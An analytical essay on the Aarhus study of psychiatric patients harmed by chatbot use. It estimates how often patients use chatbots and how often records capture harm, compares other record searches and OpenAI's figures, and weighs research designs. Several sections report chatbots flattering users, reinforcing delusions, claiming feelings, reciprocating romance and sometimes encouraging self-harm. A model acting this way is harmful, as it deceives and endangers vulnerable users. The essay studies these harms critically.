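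These surveys asked only about conversations on mental health, which is too narrow for the Aarhus study. A patient who asks ChatGPT twenty times a day how many calories are in an apple may not consider this a conversation about her mental health, but the assessors could have counted her. Surveys of any chatbot use are a closer match. *Patients prefer human psychiatrists over chatbots* (Arbanas, Periša and colleagues, 2025) studied 89 patients taking medication for a mental disorder in Croatia and in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Almost half had used ChatGPT by October 2023, less than a year after its release. The sample is small, and people who agree to question a chatbot for a study may be unusually interested in the technology.

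According to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026), 48% of people in Denmark had used generative AI in the three months before the 2025 survey, the highest share in the European Union. In the first half of 2025, Danmarks Statistik (2025), the national statistics office, found that nine out of ten Danish users of generative AI used ChatGPT, while 30% used Microsoft Copilot, the second most common program. Because most users use ChatGPT, the gaps in the study's word list are somewhat less worrying, at least where clinicians wrote down the product's name.

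The 30% and 50% in the two scenarios are thus reasonable for 2025, but both may be too high for the whole study period, which began before ChatGPT existed. A patient whose treatment ended in spring 2023 had only a few months to try it and tell staff. Even so, the first step is uncertain by a factor of perhaps two or three, far less than the later steps.

The usage figures also show how rarely the notes mention chatbot use. If only 20% of the patients used a chatbot, that would be about 10,800 people. The search found mentions for 126, or one user in 86. If 50% used one, it would be one in 214.

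### How many users come to harm

There is much less evidence on the second step. MIND asked the 105 people who had found AI helpful but had also had bad moments with it what had gone wrong. Eight said AI had given advice that made their situation worse. These eight were 2.7% of all 294 users in the survey. If the same share held for the low-harm scenario's 16,192 users, about 440 patients would have come to harm.

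That figure is unreliable and could be too high or too low. The participants were volunteers who judged their own cases, and in hindsight some may have wrongly blamed a bad week on bad advice. But the 105 did not include the 22 users who had found AI no help at all. People are also unlikely to complain about advice from a chatbot that has just confirmed their delusion. One Dutch participant did recognise the danger afterwards, and described hours of philosophical conversation with ChatGPT that had ended in a nearly psychotic state.

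Of the 197 users who answered the German clinic's question about crises, 121 had turned to a chatbot in what they considered a personal crisis, and 82 of these had found it unhelpful. Many patients therefore use chatbots at moments when a bad answer could matter, though an unhelpful answer isn't necessarily a harmful one.

### Whether patients tell staff, and whether staff write it down

Most patients who use chatbots for mental health support probably don't tell the people who treat them. Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, surveyed 276 members of the public and 73 psychology students in Belgium who used chatbots for this purpose. Of the 111 members of the public who were in psychological treatment, 71 (64%) had not told their therapist. Among members of the public whose treatment had ended, 88% had never told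 theirs, though some may have finished treatment before they first used a chatbot. Of the 42 students with current or past treatment, 35 had not told their therapist.

These people had responded to calls on LinkedIn, in newspapers and at lectures, or were earning course credit, so they may not be typical. People willing to answer a survey about their chatbot use are probably also more open about it with a therapist. Among the members of the public, 79% found the conversations helpful and 11% reported a negative experience, so the 64% mostly concerns use that patients were content with. Harmful use could be harder to talk about, but staff can also learn of it without the patient telling them, for instance when a worried relative phones the ward.

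Among the young Americans who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, 63% had told nobody. *The Parallel Consultation* points out that the survey did not ask about doctors separately, so it doesn't show how many had told one. The share who had told a physician can't have been higher than 16%, because only 16% had told a trusted adult, a category that included parents, teachers and physicians. Users who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health were no more likely than others to have told anyone (odds ratio 1.01), though the interval was wide, from 0.43 to 2.35.

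If harmed patients told staff at the Belgian rate of 36%, staff would have to write down about seven in ten of these conversations in a recognisable form in the low-harm scenario, but only about one in 24 in the high-harm scenario. Seven in ten seems high for a subject that staff had no routine for recording, but they are supposed to describe things like a patient's worsening delusion.

No survey has measured this step directly. In existing surveys, clinicians report whether they have come across such patients. In April 2026 the American Psychological Association (APA) found that 77% of psychologists had treated patients who used AI for mental health support, *The Parallel Consultation* reports. The APA had invited more than 19,700 psychologists and received 1,242 answers, a response rate of 6.3%, according to the medical information service epocrates. Of the psychologists who described such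 patients, 15% reported distorted thinking or delusions in those patients.

Both percentages are shares of psychologists, not patients. A psychologist who has treated 200 people and knows that one of them uses ChatGPT counts toward the 77%. Psychologists with something to report were probably also more likely to reply. Still, more than three-quarters of these psychologists knew of at least one such patient, while the Danish notes mention chatbots for only about one patient in 430. The later date of the APA survey explains part of the difference. Another part is probably that clinicians hear about chatbots more often than they write about them.

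A smaller survey shows how easily use and harm get mixed up. In early 2026 the Society of Digital Psychiatry asked its members whether they had treated patients whose beliefs or symptoms AI had influenced, and 31 of the 93 who answered said yes. But JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* presents the same 31 answers as the share of professionals who had met someone using AI for mental health purposes. By the first wording, a third of the respondents had seen a possible effect on a patient's illness, but by the second they may only have met a patient who talks to ChatGPT about feeling low.

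### Is 38 the tip of the iceberg?

Østergaard called the recorded cases "the tip of the iceberg" and told Aarhus University that "there are likely far more that have gone undetected."

He is almost certainly right that more than 38 patients used chatbots in ways that would meet the study's criterion. For the 38 to be all of them, staff would have had to learn of every potentially harmful case and write it down in words the search could find, while recording only about one in a hundred other users. The surveys of disclosure make that very implausible. How many more there are is uncertain. In the low-harm scenario, about four patients came to harm for every one the assessors counted, and in the high-harm scenario about 71.

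The claim is harder to defend when it concerns harm that chatbots actually caused. Some of the 38 patients might have become just as ill without a chatbot, which would make them false positives in the formula. The next table shows how many patients chatbots would have harmed, given the number of false positives among the 38 and the share of harmed patients that the whole process finds. That share is 23.5% in the low-harm scenario (25% of 94%) and 1.4% in the high-harm scenario.

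| False positives among the 38 | Process finds 23.5% of harmed patients | Process finds 1.4% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 162 | about 2,700 |
| Half | 81 | about 1,350 |
| Nine in ten | 16 | about 270 |
| All | 0 | 0 |

The true number of harmed patients could therefore be lower than 38. With good recording and many false positives, it could be 16, and if none of the 38 came to harm through a chatbot, the records contain no evidence of harm to extrapolate from. But the real total would be higher than 38 even if only a few of the cases were true. Nine would be enough if the process finds 23.5% of harmed patients, and one would be enough if it finds 1.4%. Østergaard is therefore probably right here too, but this is a judgement about how many of the cases are likely to be real, which can't be determined from the count alone.

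### Why the number of notes rose

According to Aarhus University, there was a clear increase over the period in record entries about potentially harmful chatbot use, a narrower category than all notes that mention chatbots. Because the period began before ChatGPT's release, the total number of notes mentioning chatbots was bound to rise, and entries about potential harm would have risen from almost nothing even if the danger to each user had stayed the same.

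At least three things could have raised the number: more patients using chatbots, more staff writing about them, and more harm per user. These effects multiply, so if twice as many patients use chatbots as the year before, and staff become twice as likely to write down what they hear, the number of notes quadruples even if chatbots are no more dangerous.

There is good evidence of growing use. Danmarks Statistik (2026) found that the share of Danes who used AI rose between 2024 and 2025 for every purpose it asked about. The smallest rise was for school and education, from 15% to 17%. In the United States, McBain and colleagues' figure of 19% was up from 13% in their survey a year earlier, though the wording of the question had changed slightly. Staff awareness probably grew too, as Østergaard acknowledges. Harm per user could also have grown, for instance if patients had longer conversations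 or newer models agreed with them more readily, but a rising count is not evidence of this.

Comparing the potentially harmful notes with the other matching notes would help separate the explanations. If both kinds grew at the same pace, more chatbot use and a general interest in chatbots among staff would be enough to explain the rise. If the potentially harmful notes grew faster, the danger to each user might have increased, but staff might also have become better at noticing harm in particular. A nurse who has read a news story about ChatGPT and delusions will probably mention the program when a patient's delusion involves it, but leave it out when a patient uses it for a shopping list.

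The numbers are too small for a precise comparison. The 38 patients average little more than one a month over the period after ChatGPT's release. Counting notes also gives extra weight to patients whom staff wrote about repeatedly. Of the 181 matching notes, 55 concern a patient who had an earlier match, and a single long hospital stay in spring 2025 could have produced a visible jump. Counting each patient once, at the first matching note, would avoid this problem.

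### OpenAI's 0.07%

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. That is 70,000 people for every 100 million weekly users. The percentage matches the Danish figure by coincidence, so it does not confirm that figure.

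OpenAI estimated how many users showed signs of illness, whatever the cause. A man with schizophrenia who tells ChatGPT that he is being persecuted would count even if he then called his psychiatrist on ChatGPT's advice. Some people with psychotic illnesses use ChatGPT, so the figure would be above zero even if ChatGPT never made anyone worse. The 0.07% also leaves out most of what the Danish assessors included. OpenAI has a separate estimate of 0.15% for users whose conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but no estimate for eating disorders.

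The groups and periods differ too. OpenAI's figure is a share of everyone who used ChatGPT that week, most of whom are not psychiatric patients. The Danish figure is a share of psychiatric patients, many of whom did not use ChatGPT, and it covers nearly three years, so it can't be compared directly with a weekly one. For a fixed group of users, the share showing signs over a year would be 0.07% if the same people showed them every week, and about 3.6% if different people did each week.

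OpenAI has a great advantage over a hospital because it can analyse the messages themselves, without relying on patients to tell a doctor and the doctor to write it down. But its detection system can also flag users by mistake. Suppose 50 of 100,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system catches 40 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.03% of the other users, that adds about 30 people, bringing the total to 70, or 0.07%. If it wrongly flagged 0.07% of the other users, it would reach the same total without finding a single real case. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives and that small differences in measurement can change the results considerably, but the announcement doesn't give the system's error rate. It also doesn't report what happened to the flagged users afterwards, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT's replies made any of them worse.

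## What other record searches found and which designs could answer more

The closest counterpart to the Aarhus study is Bergson and colleagues' search of records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, published in JAMA Psychiatry in October 2026. They made different choices at almost every step, so comparing the two studies helps separate findings about the Aarhus patients from effects of the Aarhus method.

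### The Vanderbilt search

Clinicians at Vanderbilt searched the records because they had noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The search therefore probably counted the patients who had prompted it. Staff who had begun to talk about the subject were also more likely to write about it.

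The Vanderbilt search covered records from December 2022 to April 2026, with more than 578,000 encounters with 215,712 patients who received mental health care. The fullest account of its results is in Russian, by Лищук (2026), in *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые*. The preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, gives "ChatGPT" and "AI" as examples of the keywords. Olsen and colleagues had left out "AI". In American medical notes, it can also stand for aortic insufficiency or aromatase inhibitor, and the Vanderbilt team had to discard records unrelated to artificial intelligence. The team also discarded patients whose primary diagnosis did not include psychosis. That left 187 encounters with 73 patients aged 17 to 81, about two-thirds of them men.

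Three raters read the notes and judged that chatbot use had worsened the psychosis of 28 patients, whom they classed as having "AI psychosis". Another 17 had used a chatbot neutrally, for example to find recipes. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes mentioned no chatbot use. The 0.013% is the first group divided by all 215,712 patients.

The keyword "ChatGPT" identified 15 of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, and other terms identified the remaining 13. The Aarhus word list would have found the first 15, plus any of the other 13 whose notes contained "chatbot", for a total of between 54% and 100% of these cases.

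In the result that drew most attention, 17 of the 28 patients with AI psychosis (60.7%) were psychotic for the first time, compared with 3 of the 17 neutral users (17.6%, p = 0.006) and 8 of the 28 patients with delusions about AI but no documented use (28.6%, p = 0.03). Patients with AI psychosis were also younger and more often had a diagnosis of unspecified psychosis, but they did not differ significantly in earlier psychiatric admissions, prescriptions or suicide attempts. The analysis compared at least six characteristics, so a p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence on its own, but 0.006 is more convincing.

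Most cases were first episodes, but that does not mean patients in a first episode are more likely to become cases. The headline in Psychiatric News confuses the two claims. Comparing the 45 patients with documented chatbot use by episode comes closer to testing the second claim. The raters classed 17 of the 20 patients in a first episode (85%) and 11 of the other 25 (44%) as having AI psychosis, an odds ratio of 7.2 (95% confidence interval about 1.7 to 31).

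Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, thinks people in early psychosis are vulnerable because they are confused by what is happening to them and "hungry for answers", which a chatbot always supplies. That is plausible, but staff may also be more likely to record chatbot use in new patients. When a young man arrives psychotic for the first time, clinicians ask him and his parents what has changed in recent months, and they will hear about a new habit of talking to ChatGPT all night. If the ward has known a patient for fifteen years, they may only ask whether he has taken his medication. Age could also explain part of the pattern, since young people use chatbots more and psychosis usually begins early in adult life.

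A first episode also doesn't mean that the chatbot started the illness. The raters applied the four roles that Flathers, Roux and Torous had proposed, and called the chatbot an amplifier for 18 patients (64.3%), the object of the delusion for six (21.4%), a catalyst for three (10.7%) and a co-author for one (3.6%). Лищук gives 63.4% for amplifier and 4.6% for co-author, which don't match the counts. Only three cases were rated catalyst, so the chatbot had another role for at least 14 of the 17 patients in a first episode, usually worsening symptoms that had already begun. The team lists the rating system's lack of clinical validation as a limitation.

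Of the 28 cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers connect this with that model's sycophancy. About 57% of the search period fell after the release, so about 16 cases would be expected after it if they were spread evenly. But chatbot use and staff awareness were also growing, so cases might have risen similarly even if the model had not been sycophantic. In addition, the search did not match on "ChatGPT" for 13 of the 28 patients.

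### Aarhus and Vanderbilt side by side

| | Aarhus (Olsen and colleagues) | Vanderbilt (Bergson and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 53,974 in one region's psychiatric services | 215,712 receiving mental health care at one medical center |
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Search terms | "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and variants | AI keywords, including "ChatGPT" and "AI" |
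| Diagnoses | All | Psychosis only |
| Rule for a case | Notes compatible with use that potentially contributed to any psychiatric symptom | Chatbot use worsened psychosis |
| Raters | Two | Three |
| Comparison groups | None, though the team counted constructive and practical uses | 17 neutral users, and 28 patients with delusions about AI but no documented use |
| Cases | 38 (0.07%) | 28 (0.013%) |

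The Danish share is more than five times the American one, but most of the gap comes from the definitions. Eating disorders, self-harm and compulsions were eligible only in the Aarhus study. The 11 Danish patients whose main problem was delusions make up 0.020% of 53,974. The Danish criterion also allowed delusions about a chatbot, so the fairest American figure may include the 28 patients without documented chatbot use, which raises it from 0.013% to 0.026%, or 56 patients. Both American figures fall within the 95% confidence interval for the Danish delusions share, which runs from about 0.010% to 0.036%.

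Even this comparison is rough. A Danish patient with mania and delusions may be missing from the 11, because each patient got only one label. The American search ended ten months later, when more people used chatbots. A medical center that also treats mild depression and sleeplessness has more patients who are unlikely to become psychotic, which lowers its percentage. An American patient may also be treated for a psychotic episode at another hospital, whereas nearly all hospital psychiatry in the Danish region uses one record system. Any of these differences could change a percentage by half or more, so the figures may be similar by coincidence. Both figures also depend on what patients told staff and what staff wrote down.

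### What the comparison groups can settle

Of the 56 Vanderbilt patients whose psychosis involved AI, half had delusions about AI but no recorded contact with a chatbot. If the Danish notes were similar, many of the 11 delusion cases could concern people who feared ChatGPT without using it, though the Aarhus article does not report them separately from people who did use it.

People with psychotic illness also use chatbots for neutral purposes, such as finding recipes. The team found the difference in first episodes by comparing the harmful cases with these neutral users.

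However, none of the three groups shows what would have happened without a chatbot. To find out, Bergson and colleagues would have needed records of how the illness progressed in patients with psychosis who did not use one. Patients with "no documented use" can't serve as that comparison group, because a patient who believes that an AI is watching him may well have been talking to it. The team also couldn't compare how ill the neutral users became with how ill the others became and attribute the difference to the type of use, because the raters had put patients in the neutral group when their notes described no bad effect.

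The groups are also small. If half of the patients with AI psychosis had been in hospital before, compared with 30% of the 28 patients in the other group, a study of this size would find a significant difference only about one time in three. So the lack of a significant difference in admissions, prescriptions and suicide attempts doesn't show that the groups were alike.

### Two searches in England

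Hamilton Morrin, a co-author of *Characterizing the spiral*, is the applicant for a third search. South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust's *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users* describes a plan to use anonymised records to measure how often staff mention chatbots, which groups of patients are most likely to use them, and what they use them for. The researchers will also read a set of records from people with psychosis and judge whether chatbot use appears connected with symptoms starting or getting worse. The project description contains no results.

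Comparing groups of patients would fill a gap in the Aarhus article, which does not report harm by diagnosis. But the title refers to "prevalence", and a search of notes can only measure the prevalence of mentions. If staff ask about chatbots on wards for young adults but not on wards for older people, the difference in recorded use will partly reflect who was asked.

In July 2026, Gloucestershire Health and Care NHS Foundation Trust in England reported the results of a much cruder search in response to a freedom of information request (*AI chatbots and Mental Health*, 2026). It found no records containing "ChatGPT" or "AI chatbot" from January 2023 to the end of 2025, and one in 2026. The request had asked for a basic keyword search of either the patient records or the incident system, where staff report things that have gone wrong. The trust's answer calls the match an "incident", which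 suggests that it searched the incident system. The result does not show how many patients in Gloucestershire have used ChatGPT.

### When a computer sorts the notes

Researchers have to read the notes a search returns, which limits how broad the search can be. Including "AI" and "kunstig intelligens" as search terms might have returned many thousands of Danish notes. A program could do the first screening, and the Aarhus group has tried this. After the original COVID-19 search, Enevoldsen and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on text and structured data from the same region's records to recognise symptoms related to the pandemic. Such a model learns from examples that people have already sorted, then classifies notes that nobody has read.

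With this model, the team found that pandemic-related symptoms rose and fell with the pressure of the pandemic. A classifier that misses many cases can still show such a trend if it misses about the same share each month.

Finding individual patients is harder. Suppose a classifier correctly excludes 95% of irrelevant notes (its specificity) and finds 36% of relevant ones (its sensitivity). How useful it is for finding patients depends on how common relevant notes are. In the original COVID-19 search, about 12% of the notes containing a search word were relevant. The table applies these error rates to a million notes at that share and at a share of 1 in 10,000.

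| Per million notes | 12% relevant | 1 in 10,000 relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant notes | 120,000 | 100 |
| Relevant notes the classifier finds | 43,200 | 36 |
| Irrelevant notes it flags by mistake | 44,000 | 49,995 |
| Precision | 49.5% | 0.07% |

When relevant notes are rare, nearly all the notes the program flags are irrelevant. It would flag about 536,000 of the 10.7 million notes in the chatbot study, and reading those at ten seconds each would take almost 1,500 hours and turn up fewer than 400 relevant ones.

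Researchers who only want a total can correct for a classifier's known error rates without reading the notes. For this classifier, the true share is the flagged share minus 0.05, divided by 0.31 (the sensitivity of 0.36 minus the false-positive rate of 0.05). If it flags 8.72% of notes, the corrected share is 12%. But the correction is unreliable for rare events. If the true share were 1 in 10,000 and the specificity were 94.9% instead of the assumed 95%, the corrected share would be 0.33%, which is 33 times too high.

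A word filter therefore has to come first, to remove the millions of notes that mention no technology and leave a set in which relevant notes are common enough for a classifier to work. With 181 notes, however, the classifier would have discarded most of the cases and saved little work, since two people can read that many notes in an afternoon. It would become useful only with a much wider word list.

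### What language models change

The COVID-19 classifier dates from January 2022. Large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT, can sort text using a written description of what to look for, without thousands of sorted examples. The best evidence on how well they do this with rare and sensitive content comes from a study of chats, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). The study used a version of Google's Gemini 3 to score how well each of 391,562 messages matched a set of descriptions, such as "the user expresses suicidal thoughts".

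Two of the researchers then checked by hand every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts (85%) and 82 of the 133 flagged for violent ones (62%). If users wrote about half of all the messages, the model wrongly flagged 51 of roughly 196,000 user messages for violent thoughts. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.026%, compared with the 5% assumed for the classifier in the example above.

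With a false-positive rate of 0.026% and the same assumed sensitivity of 36%, a search of all 10.7 million Danish notes for something that occurs in 1 in 10,000 of them would flag about 3,200 notes, and 12% of those would be relevant. A person could read them all in about nine hours. The word filter would no longer be essential, and the search could find the man who talks to "Bobby" in notes that contain none of the listed search terms.

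But this assumes that a model makes as few mistakes with Danish clinical notes as with English chats, which nobody has shown. Moore and colleagues also set a strict threshold for these two categories, accepting only scores of nine or ten out of ten. This reduces false positives but misses more real cases, and they did not count how many. In a broader check of 560 messages over all 28 categories, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the humans. On one category, whether the chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, the model's kappa was only 0.08. The team recommends using its tool for broad statistics or as a filter before human review.

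A test on clinical notes needs to match the conditions of the search. *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes* tested language models on 499 notes by psychiatrists at Johns Hopkins, drawn in nearly equal proportions across a range of severity. That works well for testing whether a model can grade depression, but in a search for chatbot notes, a balanced test set would not reveal the problem shown in the table above. A model can do very well when half the notes are relevant and still fail when only one in 10,000 is.

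Hospitals would also have to run the models where confidential notes may lawfully go, which for the Danish notes probably means the region's own computers. South London may be further along, since NIHR Maudsley BRC's *CRIS NLP Applications Library* lists more than 80 programs already in routine use for extracting information from the free text of the trust's records. But software can't recover a conversation that staff never wrote down, so better programs can only improve how cases in the notes are found and counted.

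### Asking every patient

A service has to ask all its patients to learn how many use chatbots and how many seem to be in trouble with them. The German clinic behind *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* showed that this can be done in ordinary care by putting its questions in the electronic questionnaire that new patients completed before their clinical assessment. Patients first answered whether they had ever consulted an AI chatbot about mental health, and the remaining questions applied only to those who had.

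Still, nearly a quarter of the patients left that first question blank. Those who had used a chatbot rated how useful, understandable and trustworthy its replies were, and could describe good and bad experiences in their own words. But they were not asked directly whether a chatbot had made their symptoms worse, so the study is a much better measure of use than of harm.

Such questions need the same wording everywhere. Bernaerts and colleagues cite a review in which estimates of the share of AI users who turn to AI for their mental health ranged from 3% to 70%. Differences between countries and years alone cannot explain so wide a range, which must also reflect large differences in who was asked and how.

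A group at UCSF is developing a screening questionnaire for problematic chatbot use. Karthik Sarma explains in UCSF Magazine that it borrows from questions psychiatrists ask about gambling, such as whether the person hides the habit or has tried and failed to stop. It adds three possible signs specific to chatbots: being unable to finish tasks without one, preferring its company to that of friends and family, and trusting it over human experts or believing that it has feelings. Sarma says that none of these is necessarily a problem by itself.

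At one minute per patient, asking all 53,974 Danish patients about chatbot use would have taken only about 900 hours over nearly three years. Asking also raises few ethical difficulties, as long as somebody follows up when a patient reports a crisis. The main weakness is that patients have to recognise the problem. A woman who believes that ChatGPT has chosen her will not tick a box marked "made me worse", so staff would have to rate her symptoms separately. Even then, the results would show only the prevalence of suspected harm.

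### Following people over time

In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) used a large survey to examine how psychosis risk relates to how often and why people use generative AI. Because they surveyed people at only one point in time, a link between the two wouldn't show whether the chatbot use or the symptoms came first.

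A cohort study with dated measurements could distinguish between some of these explanations. Researchers would recruit people at raised risk of psychosis, since too few others develop it, and record their chatbot use, sleep and symptoms at regular intervals. If use usually climbed only after a person had stopped sleeping and begun to have strange ideas, reverse causation would look more likely. If use climbed first, it would remain a possible cause.

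Such a study is expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between relapse rates of 20% in light users and 30% in heavy users, the researchers would need about 290 people in each group. Interviewing all 580 monthly for a year would mean nearly 7,000 interviews. If each interview takes an hour, including paperwork, that is a year of full-time work for about four people. Detecting a smaller difference would require many more participants.

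Researchers who see that a participant is becoming psychotic also have an ethical duty to help him get treatment, which changes the course they wanted to observe. Dates alone don't remove confounding. The first signs of psychosis can be so slight that neither the patient nor an interviewer notices them, so increased chatbot use may appear to precede the psychosis when it actually began afterward. In March 2026, Moore and colleagues still described a "strong need" for longitudinal and causal studies.

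### Reading the conversations

Chat logs include the chatbot's side of the exchange, which clinical notes almost always lack. Moore and colleagues collected logs from 19 people, or their families, who reported psychological harm. Many came through a support group, and some had already appeared in the press. The logs contained 4,761 conversations. Where the team could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o.

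The team found signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. The chatbot claimed or implied that it had feelings or consciousness in 21.2% of its messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages. When users wrote about suicidal thoughts, it discouraged self-harm or directed them to help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

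These logs are stronger evidence for Østergaard's hypothesis than test prompts, because they record real exchanges with people who came to harm. But the team excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so the sample cannot show whether the same flattery is just as common in the chats of people who stay well. Conversations continued more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest. The romance may keep users talking, or people who want to talk for longer may be the ones who start a romance. The team had no official diagnoses and no record of how the users' illnesses developed.

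*Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, by López González, describes a plan by UCSF and Stanford University to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric history and treatment records. By autumn 2026, UCSF was inviting patients at its psychiatric clinics to send in their conversations. With both sources, researchers could check whether ChatGPT endorsed a belief before or after a doctor first recorded it, and whether the patient had stopped taking medication that week. They could also compare a patient's chats in good months and bad ones.

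Reading the logs takes the most work, and language models can do part of it. Consent is harder to obtain because logs contain intimate details about the patient and about relatives who never agreed to take part, and a patient in a psychotic episode may be unable to judge what he is sharing. Patients who see the chatbot as a secret ally will probably refuse. For patients willing to share them, linked logs can show in detail how a delusion and a conversation developed together, but not what would have happened to the same patient without the chatbot.

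### Changing the exposure

Only a trial can fairly compare heavy chatbot use with lighter use, or one chatbot with another. A psychiatrist quoted in Michigan Medicine's *AI chatbots spark mental health concerns, including psychosis risk* says that in some cases the delusion faded after the person simply stopped using the chatbot or asked a different one. But people who stop often also get medication, sleep and attention from worried relatives, which could explain the improvement. To test whether cutting down helps, researchers would randomly assign half of a group of heavy users to a programme that helps them use chatbots less and let the other half carry on as usual. Clinicians who don't know which group each person is in would then rate everyone's symptoms.

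The trial would need about 175 people in each group to detect a modest difference in symptom scores (0.3 standard deviations), and about 900 in each to detect a fall in relapses from 20% to 15%. Participants would know which group they were in, and many would not keep to it, because the chatbot is on their phones. The trial would also measure the combined effect of everything that changes when people put the phone down, including sleep. That combined effect is what a doctor needs to know when deciding what to advise, but it is not enough for a company deciding how to change its product.

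An experiment with altered chatbots, of the kind Østergaard called for in 2025, could answer the company's question. It would compare two versions that look the same to users, one of which agrees with them less readily. An ethical trial would recruit people who already use a chatbot and give half of them the less agreeable version. The others would keep their usual chatbot, so nobody would face a new danger. Participants would need regular checks, and the trial would need a rule for stopping early.

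Simulations can help choose which versions to try. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* reports an August 2026 study in Nature Medicine that tested nine chatbots in 810 conversations with simulated users. The 30 user profiles combined five psychological vulnerabilities, including depression and psychosis. No patient was exposed to the chatbots, but because simulated users can't become ill, the method can only rank chatbots by what they write and can't show how their replies affect people.

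AI companies could run by far the largest trial, since they regularly replace their models and could give the new one to a random group of users first. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. To detect a fall to 0.06%, it would need about a million users on each version, a small fraction of those it has. But the trial would measure what people type, and a less agreeable chatbot might merely lead users to keep their delusions to themselves or take them to a competitor. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised data on harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers. To find out whether fewer users became ill, researchers would also have to link the version each user was given to their hospital records, with their consent. Denmark would be one of the easier places to do this, because every resident has a personal number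 that health services use.
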